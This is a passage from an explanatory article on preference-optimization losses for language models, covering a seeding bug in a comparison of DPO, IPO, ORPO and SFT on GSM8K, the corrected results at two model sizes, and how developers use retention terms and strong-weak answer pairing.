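A bug makes the spread between runs hard to interpret. The code that orders the data never received the random seed, and for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with the same training loss. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. All three IPO runs then scored higher than all three DPO runs, averaging 52.2 percent to DPO's 49.1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO scored higher, at 83.9 percent to IPO's 81.4.

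Imitation may explain part of the gains. In the corrected runs, plain SFT on GSM8K's own solutions reached 54.4 percent with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, above every preference loss in the table. A loss that includes SFT on correct solutions, as ORPO does, could benefit for the same reason, even if displacement plays no role. This advantage also depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters, SFT scored 76.4 percent, barely above the starting model's 75.8.

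Li also tested six methods, not including DPOP, on three general benchmarks of science questions and commonsense reasoning. At 1.5 billion parameters, their averages were within 0.47 points of each other. DPO averaged 59.24 percent, compared with 59.30 before training, so other methods had almost no loss to prevent.

The comparison can't show whether protecting the preferred response repairs harm from close pairs. Li didn't vary how close the pairs were or report how the preferred responses' probabilities changed. The pairs also covered only grade-school mathematics, where a right answer is usually easy to tell from a wrong one.

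### What developers do in practice

Retention terms are common in smaller-scale work. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* calls combining one with length-normalized DPO "a common practical choice", and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes them as a common addition to preference losses.

The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 addressed close pairs through their data instead. Pairing a strong model's answers with a much weaker one's makes near-ties in quality less likely, but it doesn't by itself keep the preferred response probable. The squeezing effect could even be stronger if the trained model would almost never write the weak model's answers. Developers could reasonably combine this pairing with a retention term, which would address a different part of the problem.
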